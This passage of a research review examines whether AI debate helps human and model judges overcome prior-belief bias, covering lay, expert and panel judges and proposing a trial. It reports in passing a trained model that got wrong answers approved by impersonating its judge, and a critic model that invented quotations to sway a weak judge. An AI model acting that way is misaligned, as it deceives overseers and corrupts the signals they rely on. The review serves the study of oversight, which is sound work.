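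Of the 38 judges whose first answer was right, 4 (11%) switched to the wrong one, and of the 54 who started wrong, 19 (35%) switched to the right one. Judges who were guessing would abandon right and wrong answers equally often, and chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. If the same 23 switches had been unrelated to the truth, accuracy would have risen by about 4 points instead of 16. Random switching therefore explains roughly a quarter of the gain, and the arguments probably explain most of the rest.

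In the consultancies, 18 of the 41 judges who started right ended up wrong (44%), and 16 of the 39 who started wrong ended up right (41%). These rates are almost equal, as they would be if the judges' changes of mind had nothing to do with the truth. Yet the judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 among debate judges.

Two other groups read debates in the same way before a group discussion. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Neither rise was statistically significant, but both groups started close to 50%, so guessing can't explain them. Combining all 324 people who read a debate and answered the same question again gives a rise from 48.5% to 58.6%, which makes 10 points a better estimate of the benefit than 16.

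In the main debate experiment, the accuracy gap between judges with a true general belief and those with a false one narrowed from 42 to 26 percentage points. In consultancy, it stayed at about 23 or 24 points. Judges with a false belief gained more from debate because they had twice as many wrong answers to correct. The two groups corrected their wrong answers at nearly the same rate, 13 of 36 among judges with a false belief and 6 of 18 among those with a true one. After debate, the accuracy of judges with a false belief was still slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

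Judges' general beliefs seemed to affect whether they gave up a right answer. Among judges in the three debate groups whose first answer was right, 11 of the 40 with a false general belief switched to the wrong answer, compared with 14 of the 117 with a true one. Confirmation bias would produce this difference, because the wrong answer fitted what the 40 already believed. But some of the 40 may have guessed their first answer and had no real opinion to keep.

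Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction spreads to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic, such as whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, against 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate. Their accuracy after the debate was close to that of people who answered the question they had read about, but the sample was too small to distinguish it from chance.

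The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have domain experts check them. Participants also had little invested in these topics. Someone who has never heard of exascale computing can pick one of two statements about it and later change her mind without embarrassment, unlike a referee whose career depends on a theory.

### Voting and discussion

To see whether several judges do better than one, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of the participants who had read debates into 72 groups of three. Each group's members had read the same debate, and their answers counted as votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

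These were the largest gains in the study, but part of them came from counting each group's majority answer. If three independent judges are each right 58.6% of the time, their majority will be right about 63% of the time. Counting the majority also makes results worse when most judges are wrong, which lowers the starting figure. The 216 people gained 13 points as individuals, while the groups gained 19.

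Judges' beliefs also remained a large influence when groups voted. After the debate, groups in which most members had a true general belief reached the right answer 83.3% of the time, compared with 41.7% for groups in which most had a false one. This 42-point gap was larger than the 26-point gap among single judges because voting tends to strengthen errors that members share.

Discussion did not clearly improve accuracy any further. In one experiment, groups of two to four people who had read a debate talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, each person exchanged messages with two language models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance, and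 confidence again rose by 5 points.

Answers given with more confidence after a debate were more often right, which may be why weighting votes by confidence seemed to help slightly. In a combined sample of people who had read debates, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75. Keeping only the confident answers would therefore make verdicts more reliable, but would mean discarding many answers.

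### Judges who expect the AI to be right

A judge with no opinion about a question may still have a firm opinion about the AI. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a model was right most of the time, though not always. The model was in fact right on three quarters of the questions.

In their first experiment, 192 people from Prolific answered four questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, chatted freely with the model, and answered again. The paper names the model as GPT-3.5 when describing the method, but mentions GPT-4 when introducing the experiment. Both are OpenAI models from 2023 and are far weaker than today's.

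Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting the model's answer. They answered correctly about 82% of the time when the model was right but only 37.5% of the time when it was wrong (72 of 192 cases). This difference of about 45 points shows how much their accuracy depended on the model's. It is separate from the accuracy gap by prior belief defined earlier, which depends on participants' own first answers.

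Trusting a source that is usually right is sensible, so following the model is not a bias in itself. But a judge who always follows it will never catch a mistake, and catching mistakes is the purpose of oversight. In 20 of the 72 successful cases, the model switched to the right answer during the chat. In another 40, participants found contradictions in its replies or worked out the answer from several of them. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is wrong but consistent.

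Half the participants also read short arguments for both answers, written by the model, before the chat. This is close to a one-round debate, and it gives judges the opposing case that a consider-the-opposite instruction asks them to think of themselves. These participants moved less towards the model's answer, with an average shift equivalent to going from 50% to 74% confidence in it, compared with 50% to 83% for the others. They were also right more often when the model was wrong (p < .001), although Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance.

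Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. A benefit limited to the quarter of questions the model got wrong can't raise overall accuracy by much. Participants who read both arguments also gave slightly worse-calibrated probabilities, perhaps because they trusted the model less on the many questions it got right.

The second experiment gave judges far more time and money. It used 106 British freelancers from Upwork, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks and earned at least $840. For each question, they read an answer and explanation from the June 2023 version of GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without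 it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a layperson in a useful direction.

After researching online, participants were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias and suggest that people became surer whenever they found support for any part of the explanation. The increase is hard to justify by a sensible prior belief, because participants already knew the model's answer and its reputation before they began, so only what they found online should have changed their confidence. Good research would on average have made them less sure of the wrong answers, unless the websites were misleading too.

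Another ten people answered the same questions using only web search. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more than those of the people who saw the model's answers. Two beat all 106 main participants, with about 90% and 88%, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The model's answers may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones. But ten people are too few to establish this, and Recchia and colleagues had not randomly assigned them to work alone.

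### Correcting wrong answers and keeping right ones

Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues both published enough detail to calculate the accuracy gap between judges whose first answer was right and those whose first answer was wrong. The table includes all 324 people in the second study who read a debate and answered the same question again. To remove the effect of different starting points, the last column averages the two accuracy figures, which estimates how accurate judges would have been if exactly half had started right.

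| Study and format | Accuracy after a right first answer | Accuracy after a wrong first answer | Gap | Accuracy if half had started right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 85% | 45% | 40 points | 65% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 69% | 46% | 23 points | 57% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 84% | 35% | 49 points | 59% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 56% | 41% | 15 points | 49% |

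In both studies, judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but debate did not correct more wrong answers. Its whole advantage came from judges who started with the right answer and kept it. This also explains why the accuracy gap between judges who started right and those who started wrong was wider after debate. A consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time narrows the gap by misleading judges who were right, so a small gap is a good sign only if both groups are accurate.

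The average for consultancy combines very different outcomes. In the COVID-19 study, judges who started with a false belief ended up right 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 19% of the time when it did not. With debate, they ended up right 45% of the time. A second debater protects judges from a misleading adviser, but it also means that someone always argues for their false belief.

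In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, arguments for both answers similarly made participants less likely to adopt the model's mistakes. Together, the three studies support the claim that hearing both sides makes lay judges harder to mislead. They give much less support to the claim that it corrects false beliefs people already hold, since in both studies in the table, most judges who started with a false belief still held it after the debate.

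Debate was least effective at correcting firmly held false beliefs. Rahman and colleagues grouped judges by their confidence in their first answer. Debate corrected 61.5% of wrong answers held with low confidence, 50% of those held with moderate confidence and 33.3% of those held with high confidence. Consultancy did slightly better on the high-confidence answers (41.9%), though the difference could be chance. It may be rational to keep a firm belief after a short exchange, but a judge who keeps a false one would reward the wrong debater.

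At these rates, the debater who tells the truth will win about 60% to 65% of the time if half the judges start out right, but only 35% to 45% of the time if nearly all of them start out wrong. In the second case, training would reward the falsehood more often than the truth.

Neither study in the table included a group that answered the question twice with nothing to read in between. People may improve just by thinking about a question for longer, and some changes of answer are random. The comparison with consultancy only partly makes up for the lack of such a group.

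The debaters also could not exploit the judges' beliefs, because nobody told them what a judge thought and they had not learned from earlier verdicts which arguments win. Irving and colleagues feared that debaters would learn to exploit judges' beliefs in training. Debaters who do may correct fewer false beliefs than these did.

### Language models given a false belief

Carro and colleagues also ran the debates with language models as judges, choosing models that do worse than the debaters on standard benchmarks. The judges had probably learned the correct facts in training, so the researchers had to create false beliefs. Before each debate, they instructed the judge to hold either the true or the false general belief. The table shows accuracy before and after the debate.

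| Judge model | Given the true belief | Given the false belief | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% to 93.4% | 13.1% to 8.1% | 78 to 85 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% to 99.5% | 16.7% to 5.6% | 70 to 94 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% to 100% | 6.1% to 7.6% | 93 to 92 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% to 100% | 3.5% to 20.2% | 93 to 80 points |

Whether debate corrects a language model's false belief depends on the model. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 further towards the belief they had been given, whether it was true or false. For Claude Sonnet 4, neither change was statistically significant on its own, but both were larger and significant when the model answered a related question after the debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o corrected some of their false answers, and GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 53.8% to 60.9%.

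Consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser, had the same effect on Claude Sonnet 4 as on people. The model's accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when it started with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% when it started with the false one.

These induced beliefs are a poor imitation of human ones. The model was told to answer from an assigned perspective, but also to change its view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept a false answer may have been following the first instruction, so its accuracy depends partly on how it handles conflicting instructions, which is a different problem from a person's reluctance to give up a belief.

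Without an assigned belief, the larger models were right in 85% to 93% of cases before the debate, so they had little room to improve. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, one of the small open models, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after reading the debate, which is no better than random guessing.

Panels of models did not reliably improve accuracy either. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with mixed beliefs voted, the majority's accuracy rose from 50.5% before the debate to 53.8% after it, a change that could be due to chance. Making three copies discuss the question until they agreed lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed models and personas, but did not improve panels of seven copies of one model.

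Rahman and colleagues tried to imitate their human judges by giving GPT-4o a persona based on each participant's age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs, then having it judge the same claims. GPT-4o with a persona was right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona 69.8%.

The imitations were more accurate than the people they imitated, but in debates they gave the same verdict as those people 66.1% of the time. Two judges with these levels of accuracy who made mistakes independently would agree about 61% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona agreed with the human judges slightly more often than the imitations did, at 67.9%. Models given a person's opinions evidently did not make that person's mistakes, so experiments on such models can't replace experiments on people.

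## Whether expert judges would make AI debate safer from bias

No published trial of AI debate seems to have recruited subject experts as judges and measured their prior beliefs. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose judges who were not experts in the debate topics, because debate is meant to help people judge questions beyond their own knowledge. The "experts" in the title of Michael and colleagues' paper, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, are the debaters. Any answer about expert judges is therefore an inference from studies of lay judges, language models and experts doing other work.

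### What an expert could add

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had debaters quote from a text that the judges could not read, as Michael and colleagues had done. Human judges gave the wrong answer in 161 of 953 judgements (17%), and the researchers looked for the cause of each mistake. Judges usually erred after debates because the debater with the right answer had picked poor quotations, and after consultancies because they had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. If a consultant presents no contrary evidence, the judge can't tell whether there is none or the consultant is hiding it.

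An expert judge would depend less on what the debaters choose to mention. If two systems argue about whether a drug prevents strokes and neither brings up the largest trial, a cardiologist can ask about it. She can also supply part of the case herself when the debater with the right answer argues badly. But these two studies can't show how much expertise would help, because the experimenters hid the text from the judges, who therefore couldn't be experts on it.

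Lay people seem to need help checking claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and humans try to change people's views of British policies. The experts did the persuading, and they included 56 elite competitive debaters. The AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than the experts did. Whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false (r = 0.05).

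These listeners had no second debater to point out the falsehoods, so judges in a debate might notice more of them. The AI systems' advantage over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points). This is only weak support for using expert judges, because the better-informed listeners were ordinary survey participants, and the figures compare two kinds of persuader rather than measure how well listeners resisted either one.

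The same study suggests that experts would need debaters to keep their arguments short. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so they made roughly one claim every 23 seconds, faster than any cardiologist could check them. When Hackenburg and colleagues made an AI system write at human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it.

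The best evidence that closeness to a subject improves real decisions comes from Li's study of grant reviewers, who favoured work near their own but were also better at judging its quality. However, they were choosing between proposals, and no AI system was trying to persuade them.

### Firm beliefs and personal stakes

An expert who is wrong will usually be harder to correct than a layperson who is wrong, even if she reasons perfectly. Suppose a debate goes in a way that is four times as likely if answer A is true as if answer B is. A lay judge who began by giving A a 40% chance should now give it 73%, and will choose it. An expert who began at 5% should move only to 17%, and will still choose B, which rewards the wrong debater if A is true.

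The debate would change the expert's verdict only if it were at least 19 times as likely under A as under B. For the lay judge, a ratio of 1.5 would be enough. The expert might learn more from the same transcript, because she can confirm that a trial exists and knows what its result implies. The two sides disagree mainly about whether her extra understanding makes up for her firmer belief, and nobody has measured this.

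An expert's firm beliefs are often right. If she is well calibrated, only one in twenty of the beliefs she holds with 95% confidence is false. Michael and colleagues made calibration their main requirement for judges. They argued that debate would still be useful when it can't settle a question, as long as debaters can't exploit judges who are confidently wrong. An expert who is 95% confident in her field's claims fails that requirement if only 70% of them are true.

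Consistent with this, Carro and colleagues found that lay judges who were less confident before the debate gained about 4 percentage points more from it, though the difference could be due to chance.

Professional experience of judging doesn't fully protect against bias either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judicial decisions, lists three papers reporting confirmation bias in controlled experiments with jurors and professional magistrates. It also lists anchoring and hindsight bias. The list doesn't separate jurors from magistrates, so it can't show how much legal experience reduces each bias. These results are compatible with Kahan's finding that judges ignored their politics when interpreting a statute, because a judge who can set aside her politics may still favor her first impression of the facts.

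A judge with a stake in the answer is subject to motivated reasoning as well as the effect of her prior beliefs. A researcher who has built her career on one theory may hope that the debater attacking it loses. Irving, Christiano and Amodei worried that AI systems would learn by trial and error what a judge wants to hear. If the judge is a well-known expert, AI debaters could learn this from the public record of her opinions instead.

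Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), as summarised by Carro and colleagues, argue that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. Such errors need not involve the judge's opinions. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested 369 online judges and found that manipulative styles of argument shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them, whether or not that side was right.

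A judge who rarely changes her mind also makes it harder to train honest debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to persuade a fixed AI judge of the correct verdict on mathematics problems. The model improved only slowly, but it learned to classify the solutions accurately when trained to do that itself, so the difficulty lay in convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was stubborn or that its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. A debater facing a stubborn human expert would likewise get the same reward for a good correction as for a bad one.

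One response is to select experts for how they reason as well as what they know. Irving and colleagues cite research in which cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted how much people's beliefs influenced their judgment of an argument. In another study, people who were better at imagining alternative versions of a premise showed less of this bias. Selecting for ability alone looks risky, because Kahan's review of politically charged questions found that the best reasoners were often the most divided. Irving and colleagues also suggest that judges might improve with teaching or practice.

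### How much the judge should know

Researchers have varied the judge's ability more systematically with language models than with people. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model, the proposer, solve a programming or logic problem and defend its answer. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The comparison condition had no critic. Unlike the consultants in most earlier experiments, the proposer always defended an answer it had chosen itself.

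They scored judges on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approves everything does badly. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem for itself.

| Debater and judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic | Gain from debate |
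|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 74% | 65% | 99% | 98% | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 63% | 13% | 88% | 91% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, logic | 61% | 29% | 100% | 100% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 68% | 59% | 82% | 31% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65% | 52% | 67% | 53% | −0.2 points |

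The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, although the first falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The last two are indistinguishable from zero. The debater's advantage at solving problems doesn't explain why the gains differ, since it was smaller in the first row (9 points) than in the last (13 points).

Two other factors do fit the pattern. In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to test. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic said. Because the two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, the experiment can't show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues also warn that five pairings are too few to establish a law.

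A human expert should meet the second of these conditions, since checking claims in her field is part of her job, but she is less certain to meet the first. A labour economist who judges a debate about minimum wages may already have read every paper the debaters cite and thought of every objection they raise. The debate would then add little to her own opinion, and her verdict would be about as biased as that opinion was before.

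An expert judge who gains nothing from debate could still be right more often than a layperson who gains 15 points, so her lack of improvement is not a reason to replace her with someone who knows less. The last column of the table shows how much judges gained from debate, but a developer needs the most accurate verdict. If the developer relies on such an expert, though, the safety of the process depends on her, and the debate contributes little.

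Most of the gain in the three successful pairings came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. Judges who heard a critic approved incorrect answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, and rejected correct ones about as often as judges who didn't. The critic's opening statement produced the entire gain, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. If the same holds for people, experts could read one good critique per question and use the time saved to judge more questions.

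Kenton and colleagues found a case where further rounds did help. They trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it based on a weaker judge model's verdicts. Without a critic, the model learned to get wrong answers approved, for example by writing text that looked as if it came from the judge. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, a rebuttal from the first model made the verdicts more reliable, and accuracy almost reached the level the ordinary judge had reached with a single critique. The rebuttal had made no difference in preliminary runs with the ordinary judge.

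This suggests that extra rounds help a less capable judge more, but the weakened judge is a poor stand-in for a layperson. It couldn't think at length, whereas a layperson can but lacks the facts. As far as anyone measured, neither version of the judge had a firm prior belief about the answers. The experiment also shows the danger of a judge that can't check anything. When the weakened judge was given only the solution and one critique, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed.

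Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap between debaters and judge is neither very small nor very large. They base this partly on a 2024 study by Kenton and others, which tested debate between language models when the judge could see the same information as the debaters. In those tests, debate had little advantage over asking the judge directly, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Carro and colleagues call their interpretation tentative because their own experiments did not deliberately vary the gap.

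If it is right, the case for using experts as judges should get stronger as AI systems improve. An economist has little to learn today from a debater that knows what she knows, but she may have a lot to learn from one that has found a flaw in the data that her whole field missed. The objection that experts gain too little from debate would then weaken. But she would still hold firm beliefs, and they would matter most in that case, because the correct debater would be arguing that her field is wrong.

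### Panels of experts

Using several judges could reduce the effect of any one person's beliefs. How much it helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Count a wrong verdict as 1 and a right one as 0, so that a panel's average error is the share of its members who are wrong. For *K* judges who each have an error rate *e*, and whose errors have a correlation *r* with one another, the variance of that average is:

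*e*(1 − *e*) × [1 + (*K* − 1)*r*] / *K*

The variance measures how much the share of wrong judges differs between questions. Suppose five judges are each wrong 30% of the time. If the variance is low, one or two judges will be wrong on most questions, but not always the same ones, and the rest will outvote them. If the variance is high, the judges tend to be right or wrong together, so voting does little to reduce errors.

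| Panel (*e* = 0.3) | Variance | Number of independent judges with the same variance | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five judges, *r* = 0 | 0.042 | 5 | 84% |
| Five judges, *r* = 0.5 | 0.126 | 1.7 | 77% |
| Five judges, *r* = 0.9 | 0.193 | 1.1 | 71% |
| One judge | 0.21 | 1 | 70% |

The last column is based on the further assumption that all five judges give the same verdict on a fraction *r* of questions and make independent mistakes on the rest. This is needed because a correlation alone doesn't determine how majorities behave.

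Five experts who trained in the same department, read the same journals and defend the same theory might easily have a correlation near 0.9, in which case they are worth hardly more than one independent judge. Adding members doesn't solve this, because even with a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited number of judges can't bring the variance below 0.105, the level two independent judges would achieve.

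Choosing experts from different schools reduces the variance more. Four judges from one school, whose mistakes have a correlation of 0.9, have a variance of 0.194. With two judges from each of two schools, and no correlation between the schools' mistakes, the variance falls to 0.100. An editor who picks referees from both sides of a dispute applies the same principle.

The error rate of 30% is an average over all questions, and the rate can be much higher on some of them. On a question where the school's shared theory is false, each member might be wrong 70% of the time. The majority of five such judges would be wrong 84% of the time, even if their remaining mistakes were independent. Voting strengthens a group's tendency whether or not it is correct, as it did for Carro's lay judges. A debater that discovers an argument the school likes could persuade the whole panel with it.

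There is no evidence on panels of experts judging AI debates, but when language models judge in panels outside debate, they often make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), no panel that took the middle verdict of several models clearly beat its most accurate member. On 83 items that one model confidently got wrong, the middle verdict of three others was the same wrong answer 82 times. The answer key may have been wrong on some of these items.

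*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found that juries of three small models improved accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points once the best judges were near 89% accuracy. The judges could see a reference answer, so they mostly checked whether two answers matched. Judging a debate is harder, and mistakes there may have different causes.

Discussion among judges may undo some of the benefit of using a panel. Carro and colleagues tested panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the rates were 54% and 5%.

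Minority judges had no advantage when their belief was true. In panels that did not have to agree, those with a true induced belief abandoned the right answer 26% of the time, while those with a false one adopted it 18% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, with varied personas, where 11% abandoned the right answer and 28% adopted it. These judges were language models with artificial beliefs. Carro and colleagues also varied the models and personas together, so they can't tell which helped. Still, an organiser of an expert panel could easily guard against conformity by collecting votes before anyone speaks.

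*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers human supervision of AI in general. It lists differences in people's prior beliefs as one source of systematic error in training signals. It treats as open whether developers can get better signals by weighting judges by their confidence, pooling several judges, or letting them discuss a case first. It also calls for trials of oversight methods with human participants, including cases where AI systems are not yet capable enough to perform their role.

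Weighting judges' verdicts by their confidence helps if confident judges are right more often, as they were in Carro's lay sample. But in a field split between schools, the most confident experts may be those most invested in a theory. A developer could check for this by comparing experts' past confidence with how questions in their field turned out, and give less weight to those who were often sure and wrong.

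### The missing experiment

The trial that would answer the question compares experts and lay people who start with true or false beliefs and read the same debates. The outcome is the accuracy gap by prior belief, measured separately for experts and for lay people. Carro and others came close to proposing this in an earlier paper, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). They used only language models as judges and suggested measuring judges' beliefs and testing whether debate reduces their influence. A full version could run as follows:

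1. The researchers choose questions that divide specialists but will soon have a reliable answer, such as whether a well-known psychological effect will survive a large replication.
2. Each judge gives an answer, a confidence level and the answer she would prefer to be true.
3. The judges read identical debates, with the order of the two sides varied at random. Further groups read a consultancy or nothing at all.
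4. They answer again before the replication results are public.
5. When the results arrive, the researchers work out the accuracy gap for experts and for lay people and compare the two.

Measuring preferences in the second step would help separate motivated reasoning from reliance on prior beliefs. The group that reads nothing would show how much people's answers change without a debate.

The trial would have to be large because its outcome is a difference between two differences. If accuracy is near 60%, it would need about 335 independent judgements in each of the four cells, or 1,340 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between the experts' gap and the lay judges' gap at the 5% significance level. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 750 per cell. For comparison, Carro and colleagues had 324 people who read a debate and answered the same question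 again. Rahman's 448 debates had only 51 judges, and repeated judgements by one person count for less because they are not independent.

Finding experts who are wrong would be the hardest part. If one specialist in five holds the false belief on a typical question, researchers would need to screen about 1,675 specialists to find 335 who do. Asking each specialist several questions would reduce that number but make the answers somewhat less independent. McDiarmid recruited 1,096 psychologists for a study of replications, so a trial on this scale is difficult but possible.

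Experts also differ from lay people in education, age and probably patience with long texts. Researchers can't randomly assign expertise, but they could have each expert judge debates both in her own field and in another. For example, psychologists and economists could both judge debates about psychology and economics, with each group serving as lay judges in the other's field. General ability would then affect both sides of the comparison equally.

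If the gap were smaller among experts, and experts were at least as accurate as lay people in both groups, that would support choosing experts even for disputed questions. It would also be the first direct evidence that professional training protects judgement in a debate. If experts were less accurate in either group, a smaller gap could just mean that many of them had abandoned correct beliefs because of the debate.

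If the gaps were about equal, expertise would have little effect on how much prior beliefs bias judges. A developer should then prefer whichever judges start out right more often, which on most technical questions means experts. The trial could miss a difference smaller than 15 points, so this result would not rule out a small effect.

A larger gap among experts would be harder to act on, because accuracy also depends on how often judges start with the right answer. Carro's lay judges were right 84% of the time after a right first answer and 35% after a wrong one. If half of them start right, about 60% of their final verdicts will be correct. Suppose experts are more stubborn, with figures of 90% and 20%. If 80% of them start right, 76% of their verdicts will be correct. If only 20% start right, 34% will be correct, and they will reward the wrong debater about two thirds of the time.

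With these invented figures, experts would beat lay judges whenever more than about 56% of the experts started with the right answer. Developers would do well to use experts on questions where the field has a good record, and to use lay judges or experts from different schools of thought where its record is poor or a debater challenges something most specialists take for granted. They could also ask experts to verify individual claims without telling them which answer each claim supports, an idea borrowed from results-blind review.

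Even a clear result would apply only to debaters that had not yet learned from expert verdicts. Kenton's unopposed model solved problems at first but began impersonating the judge as training went on, so a judge's accuracy at the start is a poor guide to its accuracy later. To find out whether experts stay reliable, researchers would have to train debaters on the experts' verdicts and remeasure the accuracy gap at intervals, using questions whose answers the experts don't yet know.
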